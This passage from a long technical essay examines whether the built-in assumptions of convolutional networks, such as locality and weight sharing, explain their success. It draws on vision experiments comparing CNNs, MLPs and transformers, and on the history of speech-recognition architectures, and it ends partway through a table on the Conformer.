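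But two systems can respond similarly to ordinary photographs for different reasons. If a neuron responds to the shape of an animal's head and a network unit responds to fur, the unit will predict the neuron well on most photographs because the two features usually appear together. A picture of a shaved cat would distinguish them, but such pictures are rare in a random collection of photographs. Regression makes the problem worse because it can fit the neuron's responses with any weighted combination of thousands of units. Geirhos and colleagues found that CNNs and people made nearly opposite choices between texture and shape, yet the same study noted that CNNs were the best available predictors of this part of the visual system.

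*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared 224 networks with human brain scans. CNNs and transformers predicted activity in high-level visual cortex about equally well when other factors were similar. The choice of training images made the largest and most consistent difference. Many networks with clearly different internal representations scored similarly, so the researchers suggested that the usual methods of comparison are too flexible.

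Bowers and colleagues (2022) had argued more broadly, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, that predicting responses to a collection of images does not test which features produce the prediction, and that networks fail to reproduce most findings from psychological experiments on vision. They wanted researchers to vary one property at a time, as psychologists do. Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of one network does not refute the others. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues replied that progress requires models that take actual images as input, along with shared tests for comparing them.

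Both replies are reasonable defences of using networks to study the brain, but neither makes a high prediction score good evidence that a network and a brain work in the same way. Curve detectors are a more specific resemblance, because neuroscientists have reported neurons that respond to curves, and researchers can test the detectors and the neurons with the same drawings. The most important result for the matching explanation is the tie between CNNs and transformers. If networks without convolution's preference for nearby pixels predict the cortex equally well, the resemblance to the brain cannot show that this preference explains CNNs' success.

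## Vision experiments that take the assumptions away

Two kinds of experiment test whether a CNN's assumptions cause its accuracy. Researchers can destroy the local structure of the photographs and train CNNs on the result, or they can leave the photographs intact and train networks that lack the assumptions.

### Scrambling the pixels

Suppose a researcher rearranges the pixels of every training and test image in the same random order. The images then look like television static, but only the pixels' neighbours have changed. Each image keeps its label and all its pixel values, and anyone who knows the order could restore the original.

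Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to an MLP. For example, if an image has the four pixels (5, 1, 4, 2) and a unit has the weights (2, 0, −1, 3), the weighted sum is 10 + 0 − 4 + 6 = 12. If the pixels are reordered to (4, 5, 2, 1), a unit with its weights in the same new order, (−1, 2, 3, 0), also gives 12. Every MLP for the original images therefore has an exact counterpart for the scrambled ones. Training is just as likely to find the counterpart, because the starting weights are independent random numbers whose distribution doesn't depend on the order of the pixels.

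A CNN has no such counterpart. For example, a filter can detect vertical edges by subtracting each pixel from the one to its right. After scrambling, one pair of former neighbours may lie in opposite corners of the image and another pair three rows apart. A 3 by 3 filter covers neither pair. A much larger filter would not help, because the distance and direction differ from pair to pair and the filter applies the same weights everywhere. Scrambling therefore violates the assumptions behind both locality and weight sharing. The CNN can still learn something, because its last layers combine information from the whole image.

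Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 with five networks:

- VGG11, a deep CNN
- a shallow MLP with one hidden layer of 10,000 units
- a wide, shallow MLP with as many weights as VGG11
- a seven-layer MLP, also with as many weights as VGG11
- a very small CNN with three layers and about 6,000 weights

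The researchers scrambled the images in stages, in two series that both ended with complete scrambling. One series moved large blocks first, then smaller and smaller ones. The other started with neighbouring pixels and kept the coarse layout for as long as possible. At each stage, they trained every network from scratch and tested it on images scrambled in the same way.

VGG11 recognised objects in intact photographs better than all the MLPs. Its lead shrank as the scrambling increased, and on completely scrambled images it did no better than the two MLPs of its own size. The MLPs scored about the same at every level of scrambling. The small CNN roughly equalled the MLPs on intact photographs, although the MLPs had vastly more weights. When Deza and colleagues rendered the photographs in the styles of various paintings, which made texture unreliable, the small CNN beat every MLP.

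This is the cleanest evidence so far for the fourth premise, that the match between bias and structure causes the success. Removing only the images' local structure eliminated the advantage of convolution. Size and depth cannot explain that advantage, because two of the MLPs had as many weights as VGG11 and one of them was also deep.

### Texture and average colour

Deza and colleagues then kept the images small and the networks the same, but changed the task. For the texture task, they turned each CIFAR-10 photograph into a patch of matching texture, and the network had to name the category of the original photograph. For the colour task, the network had to output the average amount of red, green and blue in a photograph.

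| Task | Best on intact images | Effect of complete scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | VGG11 | VGG11 falls to the level of the MLPs of its size |
| Classifying textures | The small CNN | Almost none on any network |
| Estimating average colour | The shallow MLPs | VGG11's error falls to about that of the shallow MLP |

The colour result arises because an average is a weighted sum in which every pixel has the same weight. A shallow MLP can compute that sum directly, while VGG11 has to compute it through many layers of small filters. This shows that VGG11 suits some questions about photographs better than others. It doesn't count against convolution in general, since a CNN with single-pixel filters and a final averaging step would also compute the answer exactly.

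The texture result fits the theory less well. Both CNNs beat the MLPs, which Deza and colleagues expected because textures consist of small repeated patterns. But the CNNs kept their lead even when scrambling destroyed those patterns. The researchers attribute this to hierarchical computation. A simpler possibility is that the networks classified these images largely by their mix of colours, which scrambling leaves intact. A filter that responds to one colour is useful at every position even in a scrambled image, so weight sharing would still help when locality could not.

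CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and an MLP might catch up if it were trained on more. The scrambling experiment therefore supports the claim that inductive biases reduce the amount of data needed, but it doesn't settle whether they are necessary.

### How far a fully connected network can go

Theorists have studied MLPs for decades, but until recently hardly anyone had reported how they perform on modern benchmarks. When Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann wrote *Scaling MLPs* (2023), they knew of no published ImageNet result for an MLP. They trained MLPs with current methods, first on each benchmark alone and then with **pre-training**, in which a network learns from a large general collection before training more briefly on the benchmark. The collection was ImageNet-21k, which after cleaning contained about 12 million photographs in some 11,000 categories.

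Augmentation here means random flips, random crops and MixUp, which blends two images and their labels. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 categories.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no augmentation | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| MLP, augmentation and much longer training | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| ResNet18 (CNN), augmentation | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |
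| Pre-trained MLP, 6 blocks, no augmentation | 69.9% | 43.0% | 15.2% |
| Pre-trained MLP, 6 blocks, augmentation | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| Pre-trained MLP, 12 blocks, augmentation | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| The same, averaged over 100 crops of each test image | 95.5% | 82.6% | 51.5% |

Without pre-training, the best MLP made three to four times as many errors on CIFAR-10 as the ResNet18, a small standard CNN, and classified fewer than half as many ImageNet images correctly. The ImageNet comparison is somewhat unfair, because the MLP received photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and the ResNet18 received them at full resolution. Even so, the MLP's deficit is large after 5,000 passes through the training images.

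After pre-training, the best MLP overtook the ResNet18 on the small CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 benchmarks but remained 18 points behind on ImageNet. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. But the MLP had trained on 12 million additional photographs that the ResNet18 had not, so the comparison shows that an MLP can become good at these tasks but doesn't show that it would match a CNN given the same data.

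### Assumptions that return through augmentation

The pre-trained MLP also relied on data augmentation, which raised the six-block version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.9% to 91.5%. An MLP with no pre-training reached 75.4% using only CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and altered copies of them, which is higher than the pre-trained MLP's 69.9% without augmentation. On this benchmark, augmentation helped more than pre-training on 12 million extra photographs. From random crops, the network learns much the same assumption that weight sharing builds into a CNN.

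Averaging over 100 crops brings in more visual assumptions. Bachmann and colleagues suspected that their MLP struggled with objects away from the centre, so they ran it on 100 random crops of each test image and averaged the scores, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 43.3% to 51.5%. Applying the same weights at many positions and pooling the results is a crude form of convolution, done by hand at test time. The two most impressive figures, 95.5% and 51.5%, therefore come from a system whose procedure includes several visual assumptions, even though its architecture has none.

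How the error scales with data is better evidence that the architecture itself can work without these assumptions, though all these runs also used augmentation. As the pre-training set grew, the part of the MLP's error on CIFAR-100 that more data could remove fell roughly as n^(−0.35), where n is the number of images, so halving it takes about seven times as many images. Favero and colleagues cite similar exponents, 0.3 to 0.5, for the best networks on ImageNet. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of the very slow improvement that the curse of dimensionality would cause in a learner that assumed only smoothness.

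As computation increases, MLPs do seem to need a greater increase in data than transformers trained on text. Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the best number of weights for an MLP grows as C^0.35 and the best number of images as C^0.65, where C is the amount of computation. With 100 times the computation, an MLP should have about five times as many weights and train on about 20 times as many images. A transformer trained on text should have about ten times as many weights and train on about ten times as much text.

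MLPs also need much less computation than CNNs with the same number of weights, which complicates comparisons between them. A CNN reuses each weight at every position, while an MLP uses each weight once per image. An MLP with 67 million weights needed 66.8 million arithmetic operations to process a 64-by-64-pixel image, while a CNN with 60 million weights needed 13 billion, almost 200 times as many. Part of a CNN's advantage over an MLP of the same size may come from this additional computation.

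### A fraction of the bias

In *Interpolated-MLPs*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small amount of convolution helps a little. They trained an MLP and a CNN side by side. After each pass through the data, they replaced the MLP's weight matrix W with (1 − α)W + αW_c, where W_c is the CNN's filter written out as a full matrix. The network remains an ordinary MLP at α = 0 and becomes the CNN at α = 1.

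On CIFAR-10 the MLP scored 58.4% and the fully converted network 62.1%, but with α = 0.01 accuracy fell to 51.5%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the two networks settle on different solutions, and a mixture of two good solutions can be a bad one. The drop does not show that a weak bias is harmful, because imposing a fraction of another network's weights is different from giving a network a mild preference for nearby pixels.

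To make the mixture possible, the researchers gave both networks 1,024 outputs in each layer, which is very few for a CNN. Comparing the two ends of the mixture shows that convolution added about four points under this restriction, far less than the 18 points between the best untransferred MLP and the ResNet18 in the earlier experiment. The ResNet18's lead must come in good part from the size and depth that weight sharing makes practical, as well as from the assumption itself.

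### Vision transformers and the amount of data

A ViT removes fewer assumptions than an MLP, since it keeps weight sharing across patches and some locality within each patch. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020) usually cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch's position code started at random values, so the network had to learn from the training data which patches were neighbours.

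"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared ViTs and ResNets pre-trained on three collections: ImageNet with 1.3 million photographs, ImageNet-21k with 14 million, and Google's private JFT-300M with 303 million. With ImageNet alone, the ViTs scored a few points below ResNets of similar size, and the large ViT did worse than the smaller one. With the larger collections, the ViTs overtook the ResNets. The best ViT reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for the best ResNet pre-trained on JFT-300M, and its pre-training took about a quarter of the computation.

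In a second experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M of different sizes, keeping the settings the same. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet50 that used similar compute when both were trained on nine million images, but better with 90 million or more. They wrote that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" and concluded that convolution helps when data are limited, but that a network can learn the relevant patterns from the images if there are enough of them.

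This is what the data-saving reading predicts. However, the crossing point depends on training as well as architecture. In 2020 a ViT with 86 million weights scored about 78% when trained on ImageNet alone. By 2024 a ViT of the same size and patch size, trained on the same photographs, reached 82.8%. Better training had produced much of the accuracy gain that came from tens of millions of additional photographs in 2020. In the 2026 ViT-5 study, a larger transformer scored half a point higher than the best comparable CNN, also without extra data.

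An MLP still seems a long way from matching a network with shared weights when both train on the same data. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a large ViT scored 99.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.3% on ImageNet, while the best MLP pre-trained on the same collection scored 95.5% and 51.5%. However, the ViT was larger and used bigger images.

### CNNs at the same scale

After 2020 many researchers came to believe that the assumptions of convolution, though helpful when data are scarce, become a handicap once data are plentiful. The evidence for this was limited, because most studies compared new transformers with ResNets designed in 2015, and the strongest ViTs had used far more computation than any CNN.

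*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a modernised CNN that did at least as well as transformers of similar size after pre-training on a large version of ImageNet. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pre-trained an existing family of CNNs, the NFNets, on JFT-4B, a collection of about four billion labelled photographs, without changing the architecture. They compared the NFNets with published ViTs given a similar amount of pre-training on three billion photographs.

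| Network | Kind | Estimated pre-training, in core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | CNN | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | ViT | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | ViT | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | ViT | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The CNN's error on held-out JFT images also fell steadily as computation increased, with no sign that convolution was holding it back. Smith and colleagues saw no strong evidence that pre-trained ViTs beat pre-trained CNNs in a fair comparison. Their CNNs, called NFNets, did have one advantage, because they run particularly well on the chips used in the experiments.

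The errors that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet's labels could hide a real difference between the architectures that tie at 90%. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports 90.88% for a hybrid of convolution and attention pre-trained on the three-billion-image collection, but the label errors also make a lead of less than half a point hard to interpret.

Still, the draw shows that convolution's assumptions aren't needed to reach the top of this benchmark when billions of images are available, and that they do no visible harm there either. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had earlier found something similar with hybrids, which used convolutional layers to prepare the input for a transformer. The hybrids did slightly better than plain ViTs when computation was limited, but the difference vanished for larger models.

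### When images are scarce

Most fields have far fewer than four billion labelled images. In *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) trained models from scratch on datasets of a few thousand to 100,000 images. A small plain ViT scored 65.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.4% for a small CNN. The ViT also scored lower than the CNN on photographs of flowers (50.1% to 66.3%) and on 200 species of birds with about 30 training images each (17.7% to 36.4%). The CNN did better even though its input images were only 32 by 32 pixels, while the ViT's were 224 by 224. The exception was a set of about 4,000 images of bowel tissue, where the ViT scored 82.0% and the CNN 77.2%.

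The researchers then used the CNN as a teacher. During training, the ViT had to reproduce the CNN's internal features at each position in the image as well as predict the correct label. Afterwards they discarded the teacher, leaving an ordinary ViT. The benefit was greatest when data were scarcest:

| Training images from CIFAR-100 | ViT alone | ViT with a CNN teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31.0% | 67.6% |
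| 25,000 | 50.3% | 76.9% |
| 50,000 | 64.7% | 82.4% |

The ViT with a teacher did better on 10,000 images than the ViT alone did on 50,000. It ended up well ahead of the teacher, so it wasn't simply copying the teacher's answers. On the bird photographs it reached 48.4%, 12 points more than the CNN that taught it.

To test whether the arrangement of the features mattered, Choi and colleagues applied a fixed scramble to their positions in the teacher's output, without removing any. Accuracy with all 50,000 images fell from 82.4% to 68.4%, which wiped out about four fifths of the gain. They conclude that the teacher passes on a convolutional bias, and that this bias lies in the spatial arrangement of its features. That is probably right, but some of the lost accuracy may have another cause. The scramble also made the ViT's task harder, because it had to send information about each part of the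 image to an unrelated position.

The same kind of bias helps much less when the network trains on more photographs. *IBiT* (Giri, 2025) added adjustable masks to a small ViT so that each patch initially attended mainly to nearby patches. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, this network scored 74.2%, against 71.5% for Giri's own run of the standard version. But Giri had trained the masked network without CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, because it interfered with the masks. With CutMix in both runs, the masks raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, to 72.2%.

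### One pixel at a time

A ViT still treats each block of neighbouring pixels as a unit. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed this last piece of locality in *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* by shrinking the patches to single pixels. Every pixel passes through the same weights and can exchange information with every other pixel. Each pixel has a position code, but these codes start at random values, so the network begins with no information about which pixels are adjacent. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would therefore make no difference to it, as with an MLP.

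On CIFAR-100, without pre-training, a small version of this network reached 86.4% accuracy with single pixels as input, compared with 83.7% with patches of 2 by 2 pixels. On ImageNet, at much lower resolution than usual, the single-pixel version was more accurate at all three network sizes, by between 0.4 and 1.3 points. It also did better at estimating depth from a photograph. It did better at image generation too, but in that test each "pixel" was a cell in a compressed grid that stood for a block of 8 by 8 real pixels, so some locality remained.

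The three-point improvement does not show that locality is harmful, because the pixel version's extra computation and finer detail could easily account for it. A CIFAR image contains 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, or 1,024 single pixels, and attention compares every unit with every other, so the pixel version makes 16 times as many comparisons. When Nguyen and colleagues instead fixed the number of units and shrank the image to fit, single pixels gave the worst results, because too little of the picture was left. The CIFAR experiment does show that a network can reach high accuracy from 50,000 small photographs with no built-in locality.

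This finding is compatible with the theorems in which locality avoids the curse of dimensionality, because most of these theorems assume that pixel values are independent or that the learner cannot adapt its features.

It also raises doubt about how much a CNN teacher adds. The smallest ViT in this study, with 2 by 2 patches and no teacher, scored 83.6% on CIFAR-100. The plain ViT of Choi and colleagues had about the same number of weights and learned from the same 50,000 images, but scored 65.1%. Its patches also covered a similar area of the original image, because Choi and colleagues had enlarged the images. The training procedure must explain most of the difference, which is larger than the gain from the teacher. A gap between a CNN and a ViT on a small dataset may therefore reflect how well researchers have tuned the ViT's training as much as what its architecture lacks.

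### Shuffling pixels before forming patches

Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove locality in another way and got a very different result. They kept patches of 256 pixels but first swapped pairs of pixels at random positions, using the same swaps for every image. The network was a medium-sized ViT trained on ImageNet at the usual resolution.

| Pairs of pixels swapped | Share of all pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
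|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 81.9% |
| 10,000 | 39.9% | 80.5% |
| 20,000 | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 57.6% |

Accuracy fell surprisingly little until almost every pixel had moved, and then it collapsed. Swapping distant pixels reduced accuracy more than swapping close ones. By contrast, deleting the position codes, which tell the network how the patches are arranged, reduced accuracy only to 81.2%. This result is similar to that of Brendel and Bethge's BagNets, which recognised many photographs from small patches without using their arrangement.

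Both experiments remove locality, so locality alone cannot explain why single pixels work and shuffled patches do not. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in weight sharing. In an ordinary patch, the first weight always applies to the top left pixel and the second to the pixel beside it, so weights that detect an edge in one patch detect the same kind of edge in any other. After shuffling, the first two pixels of one patch may come from opposite sides of the photograph, and those of the next patch from the top and bottom. The same weights still apply to every patch, but they no longer detect the same feature in each. Single pixels avoid this problem because a pixel has no internal arrangement to disturb.

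The hypothesis is plausible and fits Tomasini and Wyart's results on sparse hierarchical data, where networks with weight sharing needed many fewer training examples because features could move. But nobody in this study trained a pixel transformer with separate weights for each position, which would test the hypothesis directly. Shuffling also makes the patches much more alike, since each gets a scattered sample of the whole image, and this might hurt accuracy for reasons unrelated to weight sharing.

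A modern transformer trained on almost completely scrambled photographs scores 57.6%, the worst result in the table. That is still about as good as the standard version of AlexNet, which scores 56.5% on intact photographs.

### The bitter lesson

These experiments are often read in light of Sutton's (2019) essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have proved the most effective by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation have to build in human knowledge to make progress, but much more computation becomes available within a few years. He advised against building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and said that systems should contain only general methods for discovering such things. Convolution builds in an idea about space and a symmetry,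 so it looks like what Sutton warned against.

The rise of the ViT seems to support this, and Smith and colleagues say that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", since computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But the essay implies that built-in ideas about space are a handicap in the long run. If so, the CNN should have fallen behind by the time the training data reached four billion images, and instead it matched the ViT.

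*The Bittersweet Lesson* notes that Sutton's essay has drawn both positive and negative reactions, and the vision experiments give at least two reasons to doubt it. One is that the supposedly general systems still contain a lot of human knowledge. Someone decided that a flipped or cropped photograph should keep its label, which is also an assumption about symmetry, and this decision helped the MLPs on CIFAR-10 more than 12 million photographs did. Nobody has shown that MLPs do well without such augmentation at any scale tried so far, though Sutton could reply that it is easy to drop as data grow.

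The other reason is that cheaper computation does not produce more labelled images of diseased tissue or rare birds. Sutton's argument concerns the long run in fields where both computation and data can grow. When Choi and colleagues trained a ViT on their smallest sample of CIFAR-100, using a convolutional teacher more than doubled its accuracy. Sutton may be right about where research should aim, but his essay may still be poor advice for a hospital with 4,000 images.

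### Saving data without being necessary

These experiments support the data-saving reading, at least for a CNN's assumptions taken together. On small datasets, CNNs beat MLPs by a wide margin and usually beat plain ViTs, and the advantage of a convolutional bias shrinks as the number of images grows. But the size of the saving varies, since augmentation and careful training can replace much of it. The pixel transformers also suggest that, in networks with attention, locality contributes less to the saving than weight sharing does.

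Networks don't need built-in locality to recognise images well if they have unlimited data. Transformers that start with no information about which pixels are adjacent recognise small photographs very well, and ViTs with very little built-in locality equal the best CNNs. Whether networks need weight sharing is unsettled. Every network that has matched CNNs on ImageNet applies the same weights at many positions, and the MLPs, which do not, remain far behind. Bachmann and colleagues found that the MLPs' error was still falling predictably as they added images, so more data may eventually close the gap, though no experiment has shown this yet.

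The historical version of the reading is much stronger, because in 2012 convolution was probably the only known way to turn a million labelled photographs and two graphics processors into a winning entry. Even with the augmentation and training methods of 2023, an MLP trained on ImageNet's own photographs reached only 31.7% accuracy, while the standard version of AlexNet, a design more than a decade older, scores 56.5%. A pixel transformer was not a realistic alternative in 2012 either, since attention of this kind had not been invented. It would also have required too much computation. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each attention operation compares about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, while a ViT with the usual patches compares about 38,000 pairs of patches.

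## Speech: the structure of sound and what recognisers assume

Convolution was probably the only practical way to win the ImageNet vision competition in 2012. Deep learning transformed speech recognition in the same years, but mostly with fully connected networks. Speech is therefore a second, and in some ways harder, test of the matching explanation.

### From air pressure to a picture

For speech recognition, a microphone typically measures air pressure 16,000 times a second. The resulting list of numbers is the **waveform**. Most recognisers convert it into a **spectrogram**, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment.

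To make a spectrogram, a program cuts the waveform into overlapping windows, usually 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. Each window holds 400 pressure values. A Fourier transform converts these into the strength of each frequency, in steps of 40 hertz (cycles per second) up to 8,000. Each window becomes one column of the grid, so a second of sound takes up 100 columns.

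Most systems then regroup the frequencies on the **mel scale**, where equal distances roughly match equal differences in perceived pitch. A common formula converts a frequency f in hertz to 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700) mels. The step from 200 to 400 hertz is 226 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,200 is only 47, because people hear the second difference as much smaller. With 80 mel bands, a second of speech is 8,000 numbers, half as many as in the waveform. The mel scale is an inductive bias that engineers took from experiments on human hearing and built into the data, so even an MLP has this bias when its input is a mel spectrogram.

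### Where sound stops resembling an image

A spectrogram looks like a photograph, and much of the case for convolution in vision also applies to speech. The energy at one time and frequency is usually similar to the energy at neighbouring times and frequencies. A word spoken half a second later produces the same pattern further to the right, so it makes sense to use the same weights at every moment.

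Position on the vertical axis, however, affects what a pattern represents. Holla (2026), in *Transformer Based Machine Fault Detection From Audio Input*, points out that an object is the same anywhere in a photograph, but similar patterns at the top and bottom of a spectrogram are different sounds. The consonants "s" and "sh" are both hisses, but most of the energy of "s" lies above about 4,000 hertz and that of "sh" starts lower, so moving the hiss down can turn "see" into "she".

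Small shifts in frequency matter less. The vowel in "beat" has two main bands of energy, called formants. In Peterson and Barney's 1952 measurements, these averaged 270 and 2,290 hertz for men and 310 and 2,790 for women. Between men and women, the lower formant moves by about one band on an 80-band mel spectrogram and the upper one by about five, but the vowel stays the same. A recogniser should therefore tolerate small shifts in frequency without treating all frequencies alike. How much it should tolerate also depends on the language, since changing the pitch of a syllable can change the word in Mandarin but seldom does in English.

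Locality is also less reliable along the frequency axis. A voice with a pitch of 120 hertz also produces energy at 240, 360, 480 and higher multiples, so parts of the spectrogram that belong together can be far apart. Sounds also add together, whereas objects in an image hide one another, so when two people talk at once, both voices appear in the same cells of the spectrogram.

### Phonemes, words and sentences

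LeCun and colleagues gave speech as an example of hierarchical composition. The lowest linguistic level consists of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, and English has about 40 of them. "Cat" and "tack" contain the same three phonemes in opposite orders, so a recogniser needs equivariance in time more than invariance. If it discarded the positions of the sounds, as BagNet discards those of its patches, it could not tell these words apart.

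Phonemes overlap because the tongue is already moving towards the next sound while it makes the current one. The "k" in "key" therefore differs from the "k" in "coo". These variants resemble the synonyms of the Random Hierarchy Model, except that the choice of synonym is random in the model, while neighbouring sounds determine the variant in speech. Evidence about one phoneme is spread over its neighbours, so a recogniser that used only 25 milliseconds of audio at a time would miss much of it.

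Above the level of phonemes, the structure of speech comes more from language than from sound. Acoustics doesn't explain why those three phonemes mean a cat. "Their" and "there" sound identical, so a recogniser has to use the other words in the sentence to choose between them. Speech is hierarchical at every level, but only the lower levels have the kind of sensory structure that Poldrack traced to physics.

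### The breakthrough without convolution over the spectrogram

Before deep learning, a typical recogniser had several separate parts. A hidden Markov model represented each word as a sequence of short states that could vary in duration. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, scored how well each moment of sound fitted each state. A pronunciation dictionary listed the sounds in each word, and a language model estimated how likely a sequence of words was.

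*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) summarised the work of four research groups that had replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. The usual measure of success is **word error rate (WER)**, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the transcript reads "the cat sat on a mat today", one word is wrong and one is extra, so the WER is 2/6, or 33%.

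| Task | Training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Bing voice search (share of sentences with an error) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% |

On Switchboard, the deep network made a third fewer errors than a Gaussian system. The Gaussian system needed about 2,000 hours of speech, more than six times as much as the network, to reach an error rate of 18.6%. These networks needed far less data even though they were stacks of fully connected layers, with no convolution over the spectrogram.

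Hinton and colleagues argued for a different match between deep networks and speech. A speaker controls only a few things, such as the positions of the tongue and lips, so the sounds of speech lie near a curved surface in the space of possible sounds. Gaussian clusters describe such a surface badly. For example, covering the surface of a sphere takes a great many of them, though a suitable formula needs only a centre and a radius. On this account, the deep network's advantage was that it could learn a curved surface efficiently. That bias is much more general than locality.

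The Switchboard recogniser had two of a CNN's biases, locality and weight sharing, in time but not in frequency. Its network took 11 successive windows as input, about an eighth of a second of sound, and was applied with the same weights at every moment of the recording, which amounts to a convolution in time. The hidden Markov model then allowed for sounds that lasted longer or shorter than usual. But the recogniser's predecessor made the same assumptions, since it also applied one set of Gaussians at every moment, so they cannot explain the improvement.

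In speech, as in vision, the helpful architecture was more than twenty years old when the breakthrough came. *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, 1989) reported that a small network that shared weights over time distinguished "b", "d" and "g" with 98.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for a hidden Markov model.

### What convolution over frequency added

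Abdel-Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*, added convolution across frequency. Their filters moved up and down the spectrogram, and pooling kept the strongest response among nearby frequencies, so a formant a band or two higher than usual gave a similar result. The researchers relied mainly on the hidden Markov model to handle variation in timing.

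The CNNs made 6 to 10% fewer errors than fully connected networks on a standard test of phoneme recognition and on voice search. Since the training data were the same, this supports the view that convolution reduces the amount of data a network needs. But the gain is modest compared with the earlier one on Switchboard, where the fully connected network had cut errors by a third.

Abdel-Hamid and colleagues also tried **limited weight sharing**, in which a filter's weights apply only within a range of neighbouring frequencies. They found that it suited speech better than using one set of weights across all frequencies, as one would expect from the difference between "s" and "sh". This is good evidence for the matching explanation, because a bias borrowed from images worked better once the researchers adapted it to the structure of sound.

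*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft, 2016) reported a word error rate of 5.8% on the Switchboard test, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. The system combined several convolutional and recurrent networks with neural language models, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

### wav2vec 2.0, Whisper and the Conformer

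Three later designs divide the work between assumptions and data in quite different ways.

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) takes the waveform as input instead of a spectrogram. Seven convolutional layers turn the waveform into a vector about every 20 milliseconds, each based on 25 milliseconds of sound, and a transformer relates these vectors to one another. The network first trains on recordings without transcripts. This training hides about half of the vectors, and for each one the network has to tell the correct sound unit apart from 100 wrong ones from the same recording. The network learns the inventory of units at the same time. It then trains on transcribed speech. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Objectives to Applications*, argue that the training task explains the hybrid design, because the network needs convolution to compress the local sound and attention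 to infer what is missing from the context.

Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), has less built in. A mel spectrogram of 30 seconds of audio passes through two small convolutional layers and then an ordinary transformer. A second transformer, the **decoder**, produces the transcript one piece of a word at a time, basing each piece partly on those before it. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web.

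The **Conformer** has more structure built in. In *Conformer: Convolution-augmented Transformer for Speech Recognition* (2020), Gulati, Qin and colleagues at Google put a convolution after the attention step in every block. Its filters are local, but each spans 32 time steps of 40 milliseconds, or about 1.3 seconds, which is long enough for a few words.

| | Input | Built into the network | Training data |
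|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Waveform | Seven convolutional layers before the transformer; positions encoded by another convolution | Up to 53,000 hours without transcripts, then 10 minutes to 960 hours with them |
| Whisper | Mel spectrogram | Two convolutional layers before the transformer; fixed position codes | 680,000 hours with transcripts of mixed quality |
| Conformer | Mel spectrogram | Convolutional first stage and convolution in every block; relative positions | 960 hours with transcripts |

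All three share weights across time, unlike an MLP that takes in a whole recording at once. Speech therefore has no counterpart to the pixel transformer, which shows that a network can work without any built-in locality.

On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, Whisper and a version of wav2vec 2.0 without a language model both had a WER of 2.7% on clean speech, although only wav2vec 2.0 had trained on LibriSpeech. On a range of other English recordings, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%. Radford and colleagues also trained Whisper models on samples of their data and found that average English WER fell from 30.5% with 3,400 hours to 10.9% with 54,000 and 9.9% with all 681,000. Larger and more varied training data can evidently make a network with few assumptions much more accurate, though the last twelvefold increase in data lowered WER by only one percentage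 point.

### Taking the convolution out of the Conformer

Gulati and colleagues converted their network into an ordinary transformer step by step, retraining it after each step on the same 960 hours, without an external language model. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it. "Other" is LibriSpeech's harder set of recordings.

| Network | WER, clean | WER, other |
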